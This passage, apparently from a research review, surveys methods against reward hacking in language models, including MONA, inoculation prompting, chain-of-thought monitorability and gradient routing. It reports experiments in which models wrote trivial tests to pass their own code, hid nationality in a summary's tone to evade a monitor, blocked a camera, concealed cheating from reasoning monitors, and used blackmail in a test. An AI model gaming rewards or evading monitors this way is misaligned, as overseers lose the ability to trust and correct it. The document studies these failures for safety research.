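Adding up the step scores can also teach the policy to pad its solutions. Three sound steps worth 0.9 each total 2.7, while ten mediocre ones worth 0.4 each total 4.0. The survey by Yang and colleagues cites work that identified summing as a main cause of reward hacking with process rewards. Valuing a solution by its weakest remaining step greatly reduced the problem. In this example, the sound solution would score 0.9 and the padded one 0.4.

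*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that after 30 updates, a video-editing agent's process reward was still rising but its outcome reward had begun to fall. The researchers then tried reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. With this change, the agent averaged 0.568 on three kinds of task, about the same as the 0.559 with outcome rewards alone. On a fourth, it improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 with outcome rewards alone.

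That remedy makes sense when the outcome is easier to trust than the judge of the steps. The opposite remedy suits the accounting example, because the agent there has learned to fake the outcome.

### Cutting the link to later rewards

Adding step scores to an outcome reward doesn't prevent such a scheme. Ordinary RL credits each step with the rewards that come after it, so a step with slightly worse approval can still be reinforced if it makes the final result look better. *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes this later credit. It trains each step only on that step's own reward, which makes the optimisation short-sighted. The foresight comes from an overseer, who judges how useful the step will be for the rest of the task.

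In state $s_i$, ordinary RL favours the action $a_i$ with the highest value of

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

and MONA favours the one with the highest value of

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, which must be given without looking at what the action led to.

Suppose a model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program that is graded on those tests. It can write thorough tests, or easy ones that all expect the same output, which a one-line program can pass. The scores in the table are invented.

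| Tests | Approval of the tests | Expected score of the program | Credit to the tests in ordinary RL | Credit to the tests in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

A model trained with ordinary RL learns to write easy tests, even though the overseer slightly prefers thorough ones. Under MONA, the program's score doesn't affect how the model learns to write tests, so it learns to write thorough ones. In the second step, it learns to write programs that pass whatever tests it has written.

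Farquhar and colleagues call the easy-tests strategy a multi-step reward hack because it needs at least two steps to get the reward. They used a diagram of which variables affect which to prove that MONA removes the incentive for such hacks. In ordinary RL, an action has a path to every later reward, so training favours actions that influence later situations. In MONA, only the action's own reward and approval count, and the action has no path to them through later situations.

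The overseer therefore doesn't need to recognise the hack. In one example from the MONA paper, an agent that earns reward for making money discovers that it can send ransomware by email, but a scanner catches the malicious code. Ordinary RL could teach the agent to compress the code until the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would earn nothing extra for compressing the code unless the overseer saw that as useful.

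### Three experiments

The first experiment used the two-step programming task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. A second copy of the model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. The program's score counted ten times as much as the tests' score. Ordinary RL and MONA used the same scoring, and the researchers trained ten models with each method.

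Models trained with ordinary RL earned more measured reward, but their programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The models had learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. MONA models earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Gemini was already good at such problems, so it was prompted to act as a bad programmer. This left room for improvement but probably also changed what the model explored.

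In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version.

Ordinary RL taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. One applicant, a teacher, had only $355 a year left after expenses. The summary praised her very low ratio of debt to income when the application described her as Welsh, but focused on how little she had to spare when it described her as English. Models trained with ordinary RL were correct more often than is possible without information about nationality. MONA models were correct about as often as is possible without that information, and changing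 the nationality on an application did not affect their decisions.

The monitor mattered very little. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, yet it still hid the information in the tone. They think Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before RL began, so it rarely tried doing so openly.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, has an agent push boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score twice. An agent that considered only its immediate reward and a good approval signal pushed in one box and stopped, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. MONA also removed this behavior from a policy that already blocked the camera when training began, so the method can work even after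 a policy has learned to cheat.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the original results for a version with a neural network. Ordinary RL ended with 91.5% hacking, while MONA ended with 0.0% hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. These figures come from the original project's published data, so they are not an independent replication.

Farquhar and colleagues report a fourth experiment that didn't work. They expected ordinary RL to teach two bidders to collude across a series of auctions, and MONA to prevent it. The bidders sometimes tried colluding but settled into normal bidding under both methods, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

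### Good strategies that nobody foresees

MONA can do better than copying an expert. If approval equals the reward that the expert would go on to earn after each action, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. A standard result in RL shows that choosing this way at every step gives a policy at least as good as the expert's. With perfect approval, MONA finds the best possible policy.

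Real overseers sometimes fail to recognize good actions. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Suppose such a move wins 80% of the time but the overseer thinks it wins 40%, while a conventional move wins 60% and the overseer estimates that correctly. MONA would teach the conventional move, while ordinary RL could discover the better one. This caution gains nothing in Go, because winning is exactly what the designer wants. But in running a company, a strategy that baffles experts and scores very well may be brilliant, or it may be exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

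A compromise is to add the rewards from the next few steps to each step's own reward. In Camera Dropbox, even when the researchers added a lot of noise to the approval signal, they found a horizon (the number of steps counted) long enough for the agent to do the task and short enough that it didn't block the camera. In a real task, where the developer may not know what the hack looks like, it would be much harder to tell when the horizon was too long.

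Short horizons also don't guarantee good behaviour. An agent can take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good, and then learn to exploit it. A model may also have goals of its own from earlier training, which MONA does not address. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer check. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because the likely harm from hacking was still limited.

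### Approval learned from outcomes

The guarantee depends on where approval comes from. In the loan task, the researchers tried replacing the overseer's judgement of each summary with the result the summary produced. To get that result, they passed the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker. The model soon learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone again, because the frozen copy responded to it. Optimisation was still limited to one step, but the approval now included information from the next step.

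The same thing would happen in the programming example. An approval model that learned to predict the program's score would rate easy tests at 1.0 and thorough ones at 0.6, so MONA would teach the AI to cheat by writing easy tests.

This matters in practice because many process reward models learn from outcomes. Labeling individual steps by hand is slow and expensive, so developers have found several ways to derive step scores from final results, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes. Some of the methods *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) reviews score a step by the estimated chance of success from that point on. Such scores can make training more efficient, but they reward a step that sets up a hack for the same reason ordinary RL would.

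Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for an overseer to judge an agent's actions. The most cautious overseer approves only actions that would help the overseer finish the task without the agent. A less cautious one predicts how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases. An overseer could also ask a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, but traders might notice a hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score without mentioning the cheating. The least cautious overseer watches the whole task and rewards each step according to the result, which is ordinary RL.

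Heath tested learned approval in Camera Dropbox. Two simple classifiers estimated the chance that an action belonged to intended behaviour and the chance that it belonged to a hack, and the reward was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that can barely push a box has little opportunity to block a camera, so the result is almost no evidence about safety. The classifiers also learned from examples labelled as hacks, which a developer facing an unknown hack wouldn't have.

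### Cheats that fit in one step

MONA does not prevent cheating that is rewarded within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write the tests honestly and then write a program that simply listed the expected outputs. A model can also tell users what they want to hear in a single reply. Wong and colleagues' model solved each problem in one response, so replacing the test function would be a single step, and MONA would be no different from ordinary RL.

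Shorter steps turn some single-step cheats into multi-step ones, which lets the overseer judge each part before the reward arrives. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a very capable agent, that might mean very small steps and many judgements. The overseer can also still be persuaded. If the agent explains its actions, the overseer may make better-informed judgements, but the agent also gains another way to win approval it doesn't deserve.

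### Describing the grader to the model

Graders make mistakes about single steps too. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to limit the effect of those mistakes by adding a description of the grader to each training prompt. The model can then learn to flatter only graders who are easily swayed, instead of everyone. At deployment, the prompt describes a stricter or fairer grader than any in training, and the developer hopes the model will answer to suit that grader.

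They ran two small experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political writing, with each example labelled as one of four slants from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, then tested the model with the label "UNBIASED". In the second, they used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem, with a label describing how readily the grader rewarded agreement with the user. For comparison, they also trained some models without labels and others with randomly assigned labels.

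| Training | Even-handed political answers | False agreement on sums | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Random labels | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Correct labels clearly helped in both cases, but they only reduced the damage from slanted data, since the most even-handed model was the untrained Llama. It also refused more often (8.7% compared with 0.5%). The model that graded the political answers came from the same family as the one that wrote the training examples, which may have affected the scores.

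The arithmetic experiment was also easier than it looks. When the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing, with $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5. If those values were evenly spread, agreeing earned 1 on average, so a model without labels had nothing to gain by correcting the user. A model with labels could use them to identify the cases where $s$ was below 1 and correcting the user already earned more. It only had to extend that pattern to a grader who gave no reward for false agreement. Even so, three of the nine runs failed to learn it. Harris and colleagues have not yet compared their method with inoculation prompting or tried it on tasks with several steps.

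### Should anyone score written reasoning?

A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, is an obvious place to apply process rewards, but safety researchers disagree about whether to do it. In ordinary outcome-based RL, the reasoning only has to help produce a good answer, so training puts little pressure on the model to make it look acceptable. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before cheating, and monitors can detect that. Scoring the reasoning could make it a less reliable account of what the model is doing.

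In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) urged developers to consider that risk when choosing training methods. But they did not call for a ban on scoring reasoning. They thought scoring might teach models to reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They wrote that developers might reasonably accept slightly less informative reasoning in exchange for much better alignment.

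Some developers have preferred not to train on their models' chains of thought. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) states that the company continued this practice. A developer can still train on chains of thought by accident if a grader receives the reasoning along with the answer. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for such accidents and credits OpenAI with apparently avoiding them.

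There may be a third option, which is to reward reasoning for being informative. One way is to give the model reward when a monitor reads it correctly, but a project by fellows at MATS, a research training programme, found that this did not reliably help. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used no monitor in training. They sampled several pieces of reasoning $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the same prompt $x$, each with its own output $o_i$, and rewarded each piece by

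$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\Big)\right]$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.6 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.3, so the bracket is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the output were equally likely after all four, the bracket would be zero, because reading the reasoning would tell an observer nothing about what the model was going to do. A separate constraint limits how far the model can change what it does after a given piece of reasoning, which makes it costly to invent a private code.

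They tested this on a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned to cheat on programming tests without revealing it in its reasoning. A monitor reading only the reasoning caught 1.4% of cheats before the extra training and 37.4% afterwards. False alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning raised detection to only 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain. Without the constraint, the monitor caught 54.5% of cheats but wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest answers.

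The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheats, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to selectively hide its reasoning. But their reward depends on how well the reasoning predicts the output, so a model gets no reward just for making a cheat sound innocent.

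## Can a prompt stop a bad behaviour from becoming a habit?

Harris and colleagues changed the training prompt to tell the model who would grade its answer. Inoculation prompting changes the prompt to ask for the behaviour the developer wants to avoid. The developer can leave the data and the reward as they are, even if they are flawed. The developer hopes the model will learn the behaviour as a response to that request, and behave well once the request is removed.

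### One example, with and without the prompt

Two groups developed the method independently in 2025 and gave their papers the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) illustrate the method with a programming problem. The prompt asks for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number, and it includes one test, which checks that the function returns 2 for 10. The solution in the training data always returns 2, so it passes the test but gives the wrong answer for 9 or 15.

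Fine-tuning on many examples like this teaches a model to write fake solutions. To inoculate the model, the researchers keep the fake solution but add a sentence to the prompt asking for code that works only on the given test. After training, they ask for code without that sentence.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that this works because the added sentence makes the bad answer less surprising. Before a network converts its scores into probabilities, each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $z_y$. If we treat the whole response as a single choice, training on it pushes that score up in proportion to

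$$\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p(y \mid x)$$

As an invented example, suppose the model would write the fake function 1% of the time after the ordinary prompt and 80% of the time after the inoculation prompt. The push is 0.99 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, where training therefore has much less to change.

The request also makes the example weaker evidence of a dishonest character, as it did in Betley and colleagues' security-course control.

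The researchers don't all agree on the explanation. In a comment on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of one of the projects recalls the original theory that the new instruction matches what training rewards, so the model never learns to disobey. The commenter now thinks the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen a cheating persona. In the terms used above, if a share $q$ of the examples contain the bad behaviour, the average push on its score is $q - p$. With $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.8$, the push is −0.3, so training under the prompt makes the behaviour less likely.

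### The first experiments

Wichers and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of flawed data. The table compares the behaviour of these models, tested without the inoculation prompt, with that of models trained on the same data in the ordinary way. In the last row, the comparison is with a model that received a safety instruction at test time.

| Model | What the data taught | What the inoculation prompt said | Result |
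|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Code that passes only the visible test | Write such code | More correct solutions and less cheating |
| Llama 3 8B | Higher scores for restaurant reviews that mention ambience | Score those reviews higher | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B | Agreeing with users about their sums | The user's answer is correct | Less false agreement with most such prompts, usually with slightly lower accuracy |
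| Qwen 2 7B | Rude, persuasive replies to Reddit posts | Reply rudely | Less harassment with four of the five prompts |

In the first experiment, models trained with two of the four prompts solved more problems than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. These models probably learned from the examples to follow instructions and write valid code, without learning to cheat by default. The method also did not significantly harm the intended skills when the data contained no bad behaviour, which matters because developers often don't know which examples are flawed.

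Small changes in wording can make a large difference. Telling Gemma to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. But *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's false claim on a version of the test that closes off shortcuts.

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt by measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the bad behaviour before training. In four of five cases, the correlation between this measure and how well the prompt later worked was between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was Qwen 2 on the programming task, where none of the prompts made the model cheat before training, yet they still worked as inoculations. This is hard to explain if the method works only by making the bad answer less surprising.

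Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation.

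The same approach worked on emergent misalignment. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it in models trained on insecure code, reward hacks, or unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow habit in each case. A placebo prompt about writing code that didn't mention the flaw gave no protection.

They also tested whether a prompt can work through an association the model has only recently learned. They taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish, though "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals. So at least part of a prompt's effect comes from what the model already associates with it.

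### What changes in reinforcement learning

Both founding papers tested only supervised fine-tuning. In RL, the model generates its own training data, so the prompt also changes what the model explores. A prompt that permits cheating makes cheating more common in the rollouts, so the model gets less practice at honest solutions, as in Khalifa and colleagues' number game.

MacDiarmid and colleagues nevertheless reported that inoculation prompting reduced the broad misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's own RL runs. Jose and Stastny found that, in a smaller environment, inoculated models learned to hack but ended up about as well aligned as models that never had. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in the open models they tested. Anthropic has still used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude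 Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026).

*Alex Mallen's Shortform* points out that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's RL runs, while fine-tuning needed quite specific ones. One likely reason is that in RL the model wrote its rollouts in response to the prompt, so the prompt already accounts for any cheats they contain. In fine-tuning, the answers usually come from another source, and a vague request to cheat may not make the particular cheat in an answer more likely.

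Azarbal and colleagues (2025) proposed recontextualisation, which uses different prompts for exploration and learning. The model writes its rollouts under a prompt that discourages the bad behaviour, and the training program then updates the weights as if the prompt had permitted it. Suppose the model would cheat in 12 of 16 rollouts under a permissive prompt, but in only one under a discouraging prompt. Recontextualisation trains on the rollouts from the discouraging prompt with the permissive prompt attached. The model learns from the honest rollouts to behave well even when it has permission not to. The one cheating rollout may still receive a large advantage, but the model learns cheating as something the prompt allowed.

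Tan and colleagues describe Azarbal's results as evidence that this can reduce reward gaming in RL. The drawback is that the model trains on answers it might not have written under the prompt attached to them. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried a related method. They rewrote the prompts in finished episodes to say that hacking was fine, then fine-tuned a model on the result. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional misalignment* that this model was still misaligned, especially on agent tasks.

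### Shaping motives as well as actions

Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, treat inoculation as one case of a more general approach. They distinguish action exploration, the range of things a model does in training, from motivation exploration, the range of reasons it has for doing them and of ways it understands itself at the time. By "motivations" they mean features inside the network that describe the writer of a text more than the situation and that help determine behaviour in many settings. They do not claim that models feel desires.

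Riché and colleagues give the example of a simulated business negotiation. Honest collaboration, flattery and subtle coercion might all close the deal on similar terms and earn the same reward, but could lead to very different behaviour in a new situation. A developer could try to influence which motive the model learns by changing the prompt, discarding rollouts with the wrong kind of reasoning, adjusting the model's internal activity, or giving it a way to report a faulty task. Riché and colleagues think influencing motives needs particular attention from safety researchers, because companies already have a commercial reason to improve action exploration and much less reason to care why the model chose a successful action.

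Their central argument is that steering motives doesn't block any reward. A penalty for cheating takes reward away from the policy, so training can push the policy towards cheats that the monitor misses, as happened in Wong and colleagues' experiments. If the model can earn full reward with either of two motives, a developer can favour one of them with little opposing pressure from training.

This holds only if the motive makes no difference to success. Suppose eight of 16 rollouts contain reasoning about finding an exploit and the other eight about helping the user. If four rollouts of each kind pass, the average advantage is zero for both. If five of the exploit rollouts pass and only three of the helpful ones do, the averages are +0.25 and −0.25. Training then reinforces the reasoning about exploits, even though no grader scored it. On a task with a loophole, a model looking for one will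 probably find it more often, so the two motives are likely to earn different rewards.

The argument is therefore most convincing for prompts that let the model take the reward and give it an innocent reason for doing so. It is weaker for attempts to teach the model scruples, because scruples would reduce its reward on every task where cheating increases it. Protection can also weaken even when there is little pressure to evade it. In preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues, inoculation against cheating and rudeness seemed to become less effective as training went on. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt.

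Riché and colleagues also worry about rationalisation, in which a model learns to describe good motives while something else drives its behaviour. They admit that no existing result separates the effect of shaping motives from the effects of shaping actions or of inoculation itself. Perhaps the closest evidence they cite is that training on correct answers can still increase reward hacking when the accompanying reasoning discusses exploits. A cleaner test would keep the actions the same, change only the reasons the model gives for them, and compare the resulting models on new tasks.

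### Teaching the same belief through documents

A prompt protects only the training run that uses it. If a model already believed that reward hacking was acceptable in training, that belief might also protect it in later runs, including runs its developer doesn't control. Jose and Stastny tested this on Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults. One was a magazine-style article about how AI safety researchers "learned to love the hack". They trained the model on these documents, then ran RL on the programming problems with wrong tests.

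The model trained on the documents was more misaligned after it learned to hack in RL than models trained without them, although the documents had seemed to work. It described reward hacking more favourably than the original model did, applied the idea to related questions, defended it in debate and judged its own hacks more leniently.

The researchers combined ten measures into one misalignment score, including a test in which the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system. Hacking models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in separate runs, and those trained without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), although each kind had only four or five runs. Models that instead had a line in the RL prompt saying that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" scored about the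 same as models that never learned to hack.

Some of the harm came before RL, because training on the documents alone made the model do worse on the blackmail test. The documents also taught the model about the hacks, and nearly every run was hacking within 10 to 15 steps. Neither fact fully explains the result. The hacking models trained on the documents were still more misaligned when the researchers left out the blackmail test, and hacking models reached a hacking rate of about 100% with or without the documents.

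Jose and Stastny think that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. To test this, they wrote 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not seem to make. After RL, models trained on these documents gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions much more often. The link between cheating and general bad character probably comes from a vast amount of ordinary text, which 200 million tokens may be too few to outweigh. Jose and Stastny tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or better set of documents might override that link.

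The most worrying part for a developer is that the model's answers didn't match its later behaviour. Every test of the belief suggested that the documents had worked, and only another round of training showed that they hadn't. The model had the same idea available in both cases, but in the successful runs the idea was in the prompt while the model was being rewarded for hacking, and in the others the model had only learned it earlier.

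### Is the behaviour only tied to a cue?

The main objection to inoculation is that the model may keep the behaviour and learn to show it only when a certain cue is present. Testing without the inoculation prompt would then give a good result because the test left out the cue.

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and they found it after several treatments that appear to cure emergent misalignment. For example, GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary, helpful chat gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% when the prompt asked for the answer in a Python template. Misalignment also rose in the security-course control when the questions resembled a teacher's request, from near zero to 7.1% in GPT-4.1, though GPT-4o barely showed this effect.

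Some surprising prompts still triggered bad behaviour in inoculated models. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when a new prompt told it to be "maximally truth-seeking". The same instruction did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

In another experiment, the training data included 90 questions whose answers matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite composer, all in an unusual format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when asked in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation worked in nine of them, and most of these almost never called themselves Hitler. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the rate was nearly 100%. Even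 the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought back the persona in many answers. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only closely related prompts still triggered it, so the danger depends heavily on how the inoculation prompt is worded.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested the objection by training models with prompts unrelated to the bad behaviour. Any fixed sentence that is present throughout training but absent in testing could act as a cue. In most of their seven set-ups, prompts stating irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, suppressed at least some of what the model had learned. Fixed inoculation prompts also often suppressed habits the researchers wanted to keep.

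If the fixed wording of an inoculation prompt is the problem, varying it should help. Training with thousands of different wordings often restored the good habits, but also much of the bad behaviour. A simpler problem arises when a prompt asks for exactly what the data contain. The model can already produce the right output, so it has almost nothing left to learn, and it looks well behaved because it has hardly changed.

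Cues do not explain all of inoculation's effect. Riché and Warncke ran most conditions only once, and they still think that inoculation, when it works well, mainly suppresses the behaviour it targets. In Wichers and colleagues' programming experiment, unrelated instructions did much worse than inoculation prompts. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong prompt cut emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%. Some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. If a model had only tied the behaviour to that prompt, it should have shown the behaviour in full.

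The problem may also be smaller in the kind of RL that companies use, where models reason before answering and train on their own answers. Dubiński and colleagues approximated these conditions by fine-tuning models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. They then restored the inoculation prompt and asked the standard questions about unrelated topics.

| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers with the inoculation prompt |
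|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written by GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written with reasoning, which the researchers then removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written with reasoning, which they kept | 3.1% |

When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, only the exact inoculation prompt triggered misalignment, and similar and opposite prompts no longer did. This training did not help Qwen3-32B in the same way. None of these experiments used RL, so it remains uncertain how far Anthropic's good results depend on the absence of a cue.

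### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

If users can bring a behaviour back by typing something like the inoculation prompt, developers could replace the prompt with a signal that nobody can type. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, use a small set of extra weights called the inoculation adapter. They train it on examples of the bad behaviour alone, then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already produces the bad behaviour, training pushes the second less towards it. At deployment they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

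In one of the nine set-ups, the model was trained on reckless answers about extreme sports, translated into French. The aim was for it to learn French without becoming misaligned. The inoculation adapter was made from 5,000 ordinary conversations with badly misaligned answers, unrelated to sport. The adapter reduced misalignment more than an inoculation prompt did, and the model still learned about as much French.

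An adapter can also target a behaviour that no prompt can bring out. In another set-up, the model learned from French text written in a cipher that it could not use when asked. With an adapter, it learned French without reliably learning the cipher, while inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher.

Across the nine set-ups, the basic adapter strongly suppressed bad behaviour but lost more of the desired habits than an inoculation prompt did. Two variants that learn when to weaken the adapter kept more of those habits but were more susceptible to unexpected cues. The results are too uncertain to show how much better any version is than a prompt, and three of the set-ups were deliberately hard for prompts. The researchers' own summary, *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, adds that direct requests for the bad behaviour often work better after this training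 than after fine-tuning on data that never showed it. Nobody has studied adapters in RL, where they would probably distort exploration much as a permissive prompt does.

The adapter succeeded even though it contains only the behaviour itself, with no permission to cheat and no explanation of why cheating might be acceptable. Inoculation can therefore work without telling the model that it is allowed to misbehave, though a prompt that gives permission may still have an effect of its own.

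### Inventing a word for the behaviour

Africa and Holmes replace the words of an inoculation prompt with a single new token. They freeze the model and train only the token's meaning, using about a thousand pairs of answers, each with one answer that shows the bad behaviour and one that doesn't. They then use the token as the inoculation prompt and delete it from the model's vocabulary before deployment, so no text that a user types can produce it.

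They also mix in clean examples, an idea from Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, who found in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that putting the same inoculation prompt on every example creates unwanted cues and weakens good habits. Clean examples helped the model keep its good habits, but an English prompt still left an obvious trigger. After training on reckless sports advice with an English prompt, Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when users typed that prompt. When training used the deleted token instead, typing the English prompt produced misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. On the main tasks, across three models, the rate was between 12% and 32% with English prompts and no more than 8% with the token.

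The method also worked against emergent misalignment from reward hacks, but failed on sycophancy and harassment. With the mean-spirited Reddit replies, for example, Qwen scored 50 out of 100 for harassment when given the English request after training with the token, compared with about 25 after training with an English prompt. The token also made OLMo, one of the three models, lose part of the good habit the researchers wanted it to keep.

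O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents to give a new token its meaning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of text about AI systems that misbehave in a special "quarantine" mode and otherwise act normally. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice with a prompt saying it was in quarantine mode. Without that prompt, the model gave dangerous advice in 21% of answers, compared with 49% for a model that saw the same prompts but not the documents. On broader tests, misalignment fell from 41% to 17%.

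This fits Jose and Stastny's idea that documents are better at creating new associations than at overriding old ones, since the token had no earlier meaning to override. But ordinary inoculation prompts reduced dangerous advice further and preserved more of the good habits. The results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that resembled the training prompt could also bring the misbehaviour back without the token.

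Africa and Holmes delete the token, which removes the easiest way to reach the behaviour, but their analysis suggests that the behaviour stays in the network. They gave an attacker access to the weights and searched automatically for prompts that would revive it. The search failed on Qwen. On OLMo, it revived the behaviour about half as strongly as it did on a model trained with an English prompt, and on Gemma nearly as strongly.

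## Can unwanted learning be confined and removed?

Deleting a token leaves the behaviour associated with it in the network. If that behaviour were confined to a known part of the network, developers could delete that part, but ordinary training spreads learning across all the weights. Several newer methods control where learning happens, or alter the network's internal activity during training, without changing the reward.

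### Sending updates to chosen weights

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to choose which part of a network learns from each example. In its simplest form, if $L(z)$ is the model's error on example $z$ and $\theta_j$ is one of its weights, the update is

$$\Delta\theta_j \;\propto\; -\,m_j(z)\,\frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where the mask $m_j(z)$ is 1 if the weight should learn from this example and 0 if it should not. All the weights still help to produce the output. The mask affects only which of them change afterwards.

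In one test, researchers trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from the fifth of them that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They used a method called gradient routing, in which they added extra neurons, directed updates from selected words in those stories to the new neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When every forest story was labelled, leaving those stories out of the data worked very well. When only some were labelled, gradient routing worked better, and the removed ability was harder to restore by retraining on 64 forest stories. However, gradient routing made the model worse at other stories.

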